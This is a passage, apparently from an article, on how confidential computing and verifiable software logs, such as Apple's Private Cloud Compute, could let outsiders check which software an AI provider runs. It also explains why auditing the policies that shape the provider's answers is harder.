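Much of the necessary technology already exists and is called confidential computing. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can run AI models in protected environments and attest to their state, and Microsoft's Azure cloud has offered machines with this capability since 2024. Researchers have found ways to break some trusted hardware, so the guarantee depends on the chip maker and on the physical security of the data centre.

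Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, comes closest to a public version of Camargo's log. It handles some AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software for its servers and lists each release in a log that it cannot secretly alter. A user's device sends a request only to servers it can verify are running listed software. This addresses the problem of a provider showing one system and using another. Meta and Google announced similar systems in 2025 for some AI features in WhatsApp and on Google's devices.

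These systems were designed mainly to keep users' data private from the company running the servers. A provider could keep a conversation completely private and still steer the answer, as long as the steering was part of the approved software. To meet Camargo's aim, the provider would also have to commit to the policies that shape its answers and let independent auditors read them. That is harder both technically and commercially, since the policies may contain trade secrets and the rules that a provider has the best case for withholding.
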